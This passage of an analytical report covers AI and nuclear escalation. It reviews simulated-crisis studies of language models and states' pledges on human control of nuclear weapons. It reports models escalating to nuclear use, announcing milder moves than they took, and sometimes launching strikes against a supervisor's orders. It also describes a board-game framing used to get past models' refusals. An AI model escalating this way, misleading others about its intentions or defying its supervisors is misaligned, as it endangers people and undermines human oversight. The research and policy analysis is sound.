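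The fighting fits Snyder's paradox, because two nuclear powers attacked each other's territory and stopped well short of nuclear use. But it doesn't show which of Johnson's two readings is right. A conflict with a 0.1 percent chance of becoming nuclear would end without nuclear use 99.9 percent of the time, and one with a 1 percent chance would still end that way 99 percent of the time. Critics whom Johnson cites also warn that scholars draw too much of their evidence for the paradox from India and Pakistan. The two countries fought before either had nuclear weapons, so hostility may explain both the wars and the weapons.

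The drones gave both governments an option between missile strikes and a larger air war, as Lin-Greenberg's extra rungs on the escalation ladder would suggest, but they did not keep the conflict at that level. Attacks on air bases followed within about two days. Dar (2026), in *Cost Asymmetry And Escalation Dynamics*, includes recent crises between the two countries in an argument that cheap drones can exhaust expensive defences, shorten the time for decisions and lower the threshold for escalation. Dar's argument is mainly about long wars, and four days was probably too short for the cost of air defence to matter much. There is little public evidence that AI shaped either government's decisions.

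India's strike on Nur Khan air base comes closest to the dangers described above, because the base is near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. India may have wanted only to damage an important air base, but Pakistani leaders could have read the strike as a threat to their nuclear command. The Pakistani military said that the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister then denied that one was planned, so outsiders still cannot tell whether Pakistan was sending a nuclear warning.

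## How language models behave in simulated crises

People decided how far India and Pakistan would go in May 2025. In a later crisis, leaders may also consult a language model, whose advice may not reflect the restraints people have learned, such as the nuclear taboo. Researchers have tested this by having models manage simulated crises, and the results seem to contradict each other. In one set of 21 games, at least one side crossed the threshold of nuclear use in 20. In a much larger test, models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of their answers.

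### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models run simulated countries that could trade, send messages, build up their forces or attack. All five escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern. Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, and nuclear use was rare. According to a brief on the study from Stanford HAI, a research institute, the most escalatory model was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. That suggests training can add restraint, though the evidence comes from only one model.

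*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with more than 100 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis that had no nuclear options. The models and the experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. The models became more aggressive when researchers asked directly for a team's decision instead of having them first write out a discussion among its members. Telling the models about the players' backgrounds did not make them reproduce the differences between real players.

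### Payne's 21 games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in longer crises. Eight years earlier, Payne had predicted that machines would make strategy without human fear or pride. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of themselves, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. In each game, the two players led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 warheads and better technology, and the other had 347 warheads and a much larger army.

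On each turn, a model wrote an assessment of the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. The models could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. They received a description of each action but not the number the program used to score it.

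Payne also included accidents. When a model chose nuclear signalling or anything more severe, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing that choice with an action one to three steps higher on the ladder. The program reported the change to that model but showed its rival only the harsher action.

The table shows how often each model reached each level in its 14 appearances, where a model's game against itself counts as two appearances. Here, tactical nuclear weapons are those aimed at military targets, and a strategic attack is one that destroys cities.

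| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The rates of tactical use are probably somewhat too high. They seem to include every action above that step on the ladder, including a threat to destroy cities, which is not a use of nuclear weapons. In one game, Claude's written reason for preferring this threat was that it stayed "below actual nuclear use". The rates also include accidents. The program could fire a tactical weapon when a model had only moved its weapons forward.

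The menu of actions included eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, but no model chose any of them in about 650 decisions. The mildest action that any model chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up 7 percent of choices. After a nuclear-level action, which could be as mild as a signal, the rival de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

The models differed in how often they did what they had announced. Gemini did so only half the time. Claude did so 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels most of its actions were more severe than it had announced. Its rivals failed to adjust, even though they could see this pattern in the record of recent turns.

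Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than the other models'. Nine games could run for 40 turns, while 12 had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical use in 17 percent of its appearances and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75 percent of its games. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and assessed GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

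All-out nuclear attacks occurred three times, always in games with deadlines. Gemini chose one of them. The accident rule caused the other two by escalating GPT-5.2's choices, which were a final warning in one game and, in the other, a series of tactical strikes that it had described as limited to military targets. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne as saying that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold". That fairly describes how they treated tactical weapons, but the models deliberately chose all-out war only once.

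### How the game rewarded escalation

Territory decided the outcome of every game. After each turn, the side that had taken the more severe action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was larger. Each action had a severity score that the models could not see: −5 for a symbolic concession, 80 for a full conventional assault and 450 for a limited nuclear strike. A defender facing a full conventional assault would therefore lose territory by conceding and gain it by launching a limited nuclear strike. The models saw the territorial balance every turn and could learn what changed it.

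The scoring of threats added to this incentive. Until one side had used a nuclear weapon, a threat to destroy cities counted for no more than a much milder nuclear threat. Payne intended this rule to reflect the idea that such threats need action behind them to be credible, but it also made the first nuclear strike more valuable.

Players in the game earned no credit for saving lives or keeping the peace. Every game had a winner, even the one in which two copies of GPT-5.2 avoided using nuclear weapons for 40 turns and finished almost level. Real leaders can accept a draw or trade concessions. Kennedy agreed to remove US missiles from Turkey to end the Cuban missile crisis, but a player who made a similar offer in this game would only have lost territory.

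The briefings given to the models also encouraged escalation. One warned that backing down would set off a wave of defections among allies. Another said that whoever struck first "will likely survive and dominate" and that success required nuclear action. A third mentioned the nuclear taboo but added that a government facing destruction had to consider every option. In one game, Claude's reasoning cited a line from its briefing, "this opportunity may not come again", as a reason to threaten the enemy's cities.

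Payne acknowledges that these briefings also make it hard to isolate the effect of deadlines, because the scenarios with deadlines often had higher stakes. Better evidence comes from *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which ran 320 games with four models. War broke out in 65 percent of the ordinary games, but in all 80 games in which the models knew there would be exactly ten rounds. This is a familiar result in game theory. Players who expect to meet again have a reason to cooperate, and that reason disappears in the last round. If they all expect betrayal in the last round, they also have less reason to cooperate in the round before it. Allowing the models to communicate reduced the number of wars.

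The accident rule has also drawn criticism from the LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, which points out that accidents happened 46 times in the 21 games and only made matters worse. Real accidents can instead leave a side doing less than it intended, as when a missile fails to launch.

However, the models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules can't fully explain their behavior. When the models were briefed that an enemy nuclear strike was imminent, Gemini launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn of one game. Claude began another game by returning its forces to their starting positions, reasoning that the intelligence might be wrong.

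League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result when they let AI players set their own aims and describe their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. The two analysts, who work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, put the players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. But telling that side to settle the dispute on its own terms led to nuclear use. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they present this as a hypothesis.

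*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes this behavior more to the models' training data. Writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. Both explanations could be right, because a model may learn many ways to coerce an opponent from this material but use them only when it has a goal that coercion would serve.

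### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models on single decisions instead of having them play a game. The team, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned these scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences to the text. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

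In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. Less than 2 percent of any model's answers recommended nuclear use, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

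A model that showed restraint in a crisis did not always cooperate in other areas. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation in 58 percent of answers, more often than any other model, but it declined to cooperate on arms control 69 percent of the time.

The models often gave inconsistent answers to the same prompt. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of escalation prompts. A model that gives its usual answer 85 percent of the time would repeat it five times in a row about as often, since 0.85 to the fifth power is 0.44. Small differences between answers might be tolerable in an adviser, but on 24 percent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For the Chinese model DeepSeek, the figure was 42 percent.

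Language models give inconsistent advice even when they write freely instead of choosing from a list of options. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024) found that repeated answers from five earlier models differed in substance as well as wording. The advice became more consistent when the models had to respond to a specific incident, probably because fewer responses made sense.

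On average, models recommended a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 percent when advising Pakistan and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this variation may be reasonable, since Pakistan openly threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues therefore do not call the differences bias.

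Framing had a smaller effect. The team added statements that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This increased the share of nuclear options by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no clear effect on the other five models.

### Why the results differ so much

Much of the difference comes from counting games in one study and answers in the other. According to the LessWrong post, no model in Payne's games chose tactical nuclear use or anything more severe in more than about 11 percent of its actions. If turns were independent, a model with an 11 percent chance of doing so each turn would do it at least once in 83 percent of 15-turn games, and a model with a 2 percent chance would do it at least once in 26 percent. The models in Payne's games still escalated more readily, but the gap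 is much smaller than comparing 86 percent with 2 percent suggests.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences between the situations. Payne's models faced an opponent that replied, had something to win, and had a deadline that could turn a bad position into a final defeat. The benchmark has none of these pressures. Payne's models had also often faced several turns of nuclear threats before they used a weapon.

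GPT-5.2 was also tested in a third study, so its behaviour can be compared across set-ups. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power on the last move of a game against a country without nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. The instructions didn't mention civilians and said that the leadership expected to win.

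| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real country on one decision | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Beat a nuclear rival over up to 40 turns | 17% of appearances |
| Payne, with a deadline | Beat a nuclear rival within 12 to 20 turns | 100% of appearances |
| Touchent | Win a game against an unarmed rival on the last move | 93% to 100% of answers |

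GPT-5.2 varies too much in its behavior to have a single tendency to use nuclear weapons. Its restraint looks more like a default, which an instruction to win can override, than a taboo.

Part of this may have a less worrying explanation, because Touchent presented the decision as a board game, and a person might also launch a missile in a board game. Touchent used this framing because some models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. But an official could get past a model's refusal in the same way, by describing a real decision as an exercise.

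Other models in the study showed more restraint. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 percent of runs when its side would otherwise lose, but never when the sides were level or its own was ahead. When victory was already certain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English but none in Japanese, where it more often mentioned harm to people in its reasoning. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of language.

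### Whether better models are safer

More capable models have not been reliably more cautious. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 test of 12 models, including some trained to reason at length. Better reasoning did not make catastrophic choices less likely, and models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. In Touchent's study, telling Claude Sonnet to write out all its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 percent in the scenario where it was already winning.

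*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results in four simulated crises. The models' choices were close to people's in the first rounds but later diverged. The models explained their choices mostly in terms of stability, coordination and reducing risk, with little of the adversarial reasoning that was common throughout Payne's games.

There is little evidence yet on the models released in late 2026. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes an informal test in which a country could save 1,000 of its own civilians only by destroying a missile battery and killing 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 when they were Chinese. The larger Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. Despite the title, the test involved no nuclear use, and it is much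 less rigorous than the benchmark. Still, the result is a reason to keep checking whether a model's advice depends on who would die.

### What this says about advising a government

The benchmark is closer to how a planning staff might use a model, since planners often compare a short list of options. Its results suggest that a model would seldom recommend nuclear use but might fairly often recommend a nuclear threat. That is still a concern because a threat can frighten a rival into moving first, and in Payne's games threats led to further escalation more often than to retreat.

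Inconsistency could also let officials choose the advice they want. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 percent of runs, five runs have a 67 percent chance of producing at least one such recommendation. An official who favoured a threat could show the leader only that answer. Keeping a record of every run would at least show that the model's answers varied.

Payne's games are too artificial to show how often a model advising a real government would recommend nuclear use, but they identify conditions that make it more likely. League and Dawson suggest that goals cause escalation. If so, that is only partly reassuring, because a government will usually give its adviser a goal. Military orders set an objective and often a deadline. If goals and deadlines weaken a model's restraint, a test that leaves them out will make the model look safer than it would be in use.

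The danger also depends on how leaders use the model's advice. Automation bias could lead them to accept a poor recommendation, while sceptical staff might reject it. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry that AI could reinforce leaders' blind spots and flood them with information during a crisis. Either could happen even if the model never recommended a strike.

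A government would also use a system with its own instructions, classified documents and software tools, and neither study tested anything like that. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each such system separately. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame run with language models should inform policy or crisis decisions without a safety case, a documented argument backed by evidence that the use is safe, which outsiders can audit. In the meantime, he would use wargames to look for weaknesses in models that might influence decisions. That seems a sensible use of Payne's method, since a game can expose a dangerous failure even if it can't show how common the failure would be.

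### What a fair human comparison would need

Neither Payne's study nor the benchmark tested people on the same task. Comparing the models with real leaders since 1945 would mean comparing behaviour in a game with behaviour in life. League and Dawson note that wargames give human players a strong bias towards action, and Panda and Reddie suspect that people in these games also overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Experienced officials playing Payne's game, with its scoring and deadlines, might also use nuclear weapons quite often.

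A fair test would therefore give people and models the same briefings, options, scoring and time limits. It would also need some scenarios in which a concession is the best move and others in which it invites further demands. Otherwise, researchers could not tell good judgement from a habit of giving in or escalating. To measure consistency, they would have to ask the experts again after enough time for them to forget their first answers. Without such a baseline, nobody knows whether agreement on 43 percent of prompts is worse than people would manage.

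Comparing models with people would require many different participants. Jensen and colleagues left out a human baseline partly because experts disagree so sharply that a small group would not represent them. Running one model thousands of times does not replace testing several models, because each run may repeat the same bias.

Governments say that people will make the final decision, so the most useful experiment would compare teams of officials with and without a model's advice. It would be expensive, because researchers would need about 200 five-person teams in each group, or 2,000 participants, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in nuclear use from 10 to 20 percent of teams. League and Dawson propose a cheaper first step of a few hundred games with a single model, varying only whether it has a set goal and whether it picks from a menu. Researchers could use the results to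 identify which conditions most need testing with people.

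## Rules that states have begun to accept for military AI

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people, not AI, will stay in control of the use of nuclear weapons. Diplomats have also written broader principles for military AI, though the strongest military powers have been backing away from them. Most of these texts are voluntary, and none gives states a way to check what their rivals do.

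### Seven versions of human control

The most influential wording comes from a joint paper that the United States, Britain and France submitted to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in August 2022. They promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, an Arms Control Association factsheet last reviewed in July 2026, quotes this promise and collects the statements of all seven states.

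The most important word is "informing", because it extends the promise to early warning and advice. "Executing" alone would cover only the launch order and the crews who carry it out. But the promise applies only to "critical" actions, which the three governments did not define. If software discards a faint sensor reading as noise, the president will never hear about the reading, yet perhaps nobody will consider that a critical action. "Involvement" is also a low standard, because an officer could meet it by reading a computer's conclusion aloud.

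Later American texts use different wording. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress made it policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in executing a president's nuclear decisions. This doesn't cover warning or advice. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for both informing and executing such decisions, and left out the word "critical". Taken literally, this is the broadest American promise so far, but it would be hard to keep, because American warning systems already detect and track possible missiles partly automatically. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, as telling Congress in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's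 mission.

China resisted making any public declaration on the subject until November 2024, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. That month Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). This is narrower than the 2022 statement because it covers only the decision. A president who ordered a launch because he believed a false software report of an attack would still have kept this promise.

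The remaining statements leave different gaps.

| State | What it has said | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2022 | "Human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | The same sentence allows for AI in strategic systems |
| Pakistan, 2025 | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use | It urges "nuclear-weapon states" to endorse this, a treaty term that excludes Pakistan |
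| China, 2025 | People must "take the ultimate responsibility" for weapons | A person can be responsible for a decision that software in effect made |
| India, 2026 | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" | Warning and advice |
| Russia, 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" (unofficial translation) | What software may do besides |

Israel and North Korea are the two missing states. Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, so it can hardly promise how it will control them. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces instead calls for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's command system. The law does not mention AI, and may mean only that officers have standing orders to fire.

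In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which urges nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It says the doctrines should affirm that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons" and explain how governments will put this into practice. None of the seven statements includes such an explanation. More than 100 states voted for the resolution. The United States and Russia voted against it, though both say they already keep people in control. They probably did so more because they dislike letting other countries set the terms than because they want to automate a launch.

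SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about national positions and no shared understanding of basic terms such as "human control" or "human in the loop". The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop requires an operator to select and authorise each target. That definition works for a missile crew choosing among tanks, but it helps little in deciding how far a president may rely on a computer's warning. Russia has objected to putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. The objection is correct, though it also suits Russia's preference for regulating itself.

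### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

When Donald Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If the channel covers military accidents, a government whose drone had fired by mistake could explain itself quickly, even if the two sides never agree on what human control means.

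Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (quoted in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. An agreement covering all military decisions would go far beyond the one Biden and Xi reached in Lima.

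But Bessent described the agreement three ways in the same interview. The first version covered "any military decisions". In the second, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and in the third, nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. If an American patrol drone shot down a Chinese one with no human involved, it would violate the first version but probably not the other two. All three versions require only that a person be involved, which is less than requiring a person's approval.

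No written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi's view that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump also rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the talks.

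Bessent may still have described a real conversation accurately. Schelling's tacit limits were also unwritten, and some lasted for years. But rivals could see whether the other side kept those limits, which they cannot do here, and so far only Washington has said publicly that it expects this limit.

### Principles for the rest of military AI

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. States that endorse it agree to review new weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most serious uses, test systems thoroughly, train users to guard against automation bias, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The first draft contained the nuclear clause from the 2022 joint paper, but the published version omits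 it. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, says that diplomatic work on such principles has stalled under the second Trump administration.

The nuclear clause reappeared in the "Blueprint for Action" from the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in Seoul in 2024. The blueprint called human control of nuclear decisions "especially crucial". The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it. China did not, although it had joined the milder call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final declaration. The United States and China did not sign.

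The United Nations has worked longest on autonomous weapons. Government experts have met since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and in 2019 they agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020) reported that most states wanted human control to mean more than a chance to abort an attack at the last moment, but were struggling to define it. The talks require consensus, so a single government can block a treaty.

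The General Assembly votes by majority, so it can move faster, but its resolutions are not binding. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for more talks on autonomous weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed. A year later the United States also voted against a resolution on them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, but Kimball said in July that the major military powers had generally resisted negotiating one. He also described a separate round of UN exchanges on military AI as inconclusive.

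The newest proposal came from Britain on 30 November 2026, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the country would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these topics is specific to armed forces, and governments have often exempted defence from their AI rules, as the European Union did in its AI Act. Incident disclosure could matter most for strategic stability if it covered military incidents.

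Many governments have agreed on principles, but the countries with the most military AI have held back. The United States helped start the process but has since moved away from it, and its January 2026 strategy treats delay as a greater risk than imperfect AI. The exception is the promise about nuclear weapons, which the Trump administration has repeated in stronger words, perhaps because keeping it doesn't require American commanders to give up anything they want.

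### Why nobody can check

Nuclear treaties have worked partly because inspectors could take physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives an example from the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range. The treaty outlawed the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from a missile, without opening it.

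Researchers have no comparable measurement for AI. If two states agreed that no drone may attack without a person's approval, an inspector could examine a drone, its radio and its code, and find that it complies. After the inspector left, the owner could load different software in minutes and copy it to a thousand other drones the same day. From a distance, a drone that waits for approval may fly the same way as one that does not. Even with full access, an inspector could not be sure how a modern AI system would behave in combat, because researchers have no accepted method for predicting a model's behavior by examining its internal workings.

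Some rules would be easier to check than others. Kimball proposes that AI software used for early warning stay physically disconnected from the systems that launch missiles, so that no error could spread from one to the other. A government's own auditors could check for a physical connection, though no government would let a rival's engineers into its command bunkers to do so. Kimball also wants governments to keep AI out of choosing nuclear targets. This would be much harder to confirm because planners might use the same software to choose conventional targets.

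The states that most worry their neighbours also have the least to gain from signing a promise to keep people in charge. Suppose automation would raise one country's chance of retaliating after a surprise attack from 95 to 97 percent, because most of its weapons would survive anyway. For a country with a small and exposed arsenal, automation might raise the chance from 40 to 70 percent. By signing, the first country would give up 2 percentage points and the second 30. If governments reason this way, the signatories will mainly be states that give up little by signing.

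Pakistan complicates this because it has supported the principle despite its fairly small arsenal. Its support could mean that it thinks automation is dangerous even for an insecure state, or that it thinks the statement carries little risk because nobody can check it.

### Rules for behaviour at sea

Rivals can avoid part of the verification problem by regulating what machines visibly do, regardless of their software. The usual model is the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. During the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, aimed guns at each other and sometimes collided. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. The United States proposed talks the next year, and the two governments signed the agreement in May 1972.

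Under the agreement, ships watching each other must stay far enough apart to avoid a collision. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships, and must use agreed signals to show what they are about to do. Naval officers from both countries meet every year to review incidents and complaints. The agreement doesn't limit the number of ships or where they may sail.

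American officials credited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement with a sharp fall in serious incidents between the American and Soviet navies. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, large American and Soviet fleets sailed close together in the Mediterranean and mostly kept to the rules. But the agreement could not settle political disputes. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the two governments disagreed about the right to sail through Soviet coastal waters.

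Three things helped the agreement last. Both navies wanted to avoid collisions, which could sink either ship. Captains could photograph violations, so navies had evidence for their complaints. And a navy that broke the rules could expect the same treatment soon after.

Michael Horowitz has proposed a counterpart, the International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, which he developed with Paul Scharre. States would agree on how uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave near other countries' forces, how these craft should signal intentions, and what governments should do after an accident. For example, uncrewed boats might have to stay 500 metres from any crewed warship. A rival could check this with radar, without access to the boat's software. The agreement could also fill the gap left by older rules that require a lookout or cover only crewed craft.

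One important weakness in the comparison is that the 1972 agreement relied on captains' judgement. Soviet negotiators had wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans refused, and the text gives no figure for how far ships should keep clear. Software needs a figure or some other precise instruction, and an opponent who works it out can exploit it. For example, if a patrol boat always turns away at 500 metres, a few fishing boats could drive it out of a strait.

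Errors would also spread differently. A captain who sails too close endangers one ship, and an admiral can reprimand him. If a software update makes one boat misjudge distances, every boat with the same update will do so until engineers correct it, though one correction then fixes the whole fleet.

Governments are more likely to reach such an agreement than a ban on autonomous weapons, because neither side would have to give up a weapon or reveal how it works. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* makes a similar case for confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons, and suggests that it may be too early for formal arms control on AI. But rules about visible behaviour would do little about underwater drones, which are hard to observe, and nothing about software that advises a president.

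### Whether an unchecked promise is worth having

One argument for unverified pledges is that a norm can develop before anyone can enforce it. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the Lima agreement important because it showed that the United States and China could manage risk while competing. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) adds that neither country had seemed about to hand over such control. Sceptics can therefore argue that the pledge is empty because it forbids something nobody planned to do. Defenders can answer that rivals will find it easiest to agree on a limit while neither wants to break it. Perry World House thinks governments may find more to agree on where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than in most other areas of either subject, although it notes that they have not yet formally renounced automated launch.

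*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball's editorial in Arms Control Today, calls the principle of a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions, rules or any means of holding each other to account. The nuclear powers have not held sustained talks on how each plans to apply the principle.

How much a government learns from a rival's pledge depends on how risky it is for the rival to lie. Suppose the government thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its rival keeps people in control. A rival that did so would sign a pledge 95 percent of the time. If a rival that secretly did not would sign 90 percent of the time, because nobody could catch it, a signature raises the government's estimate only to 81 percent. If secret violators would sign only half the time, for fear that one of their own officers would reveal the truth,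 a signature raises the estimate to 88 percent.

Governments can make lying riskier without letting in foreign inspectors. A law like the one Congress passed gives officials a reason to refuse an order to automate and legislators a reason to ask questions. A published doctrine, of the kind the UN resolution requests, shapes how a country trains its officers and builds its systems, and many people would notice if practice departed from it. These methods work better in countries with a free press and an independent legislature than in China, Russia or North Korea. Beijing therefore probably has more reason to believe American promises than Washington has to believe Chinese ones, though Chinese officials may not think so.

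The nuclear taboo grew for decades without any inspection, but the submarine protocol of 1936 collapsed within a year of war breaking out because obeying it was dangerous. A state whose weapons and leaders could survive an attack risks little by waiting for a person to decide, so its promise of human control resembles the nuclear taboo. For a state that expects to lose both within minutes, waiting is dangerous, so the promise looks more like the submarine protocol, and better wording would not make it safer to keep.
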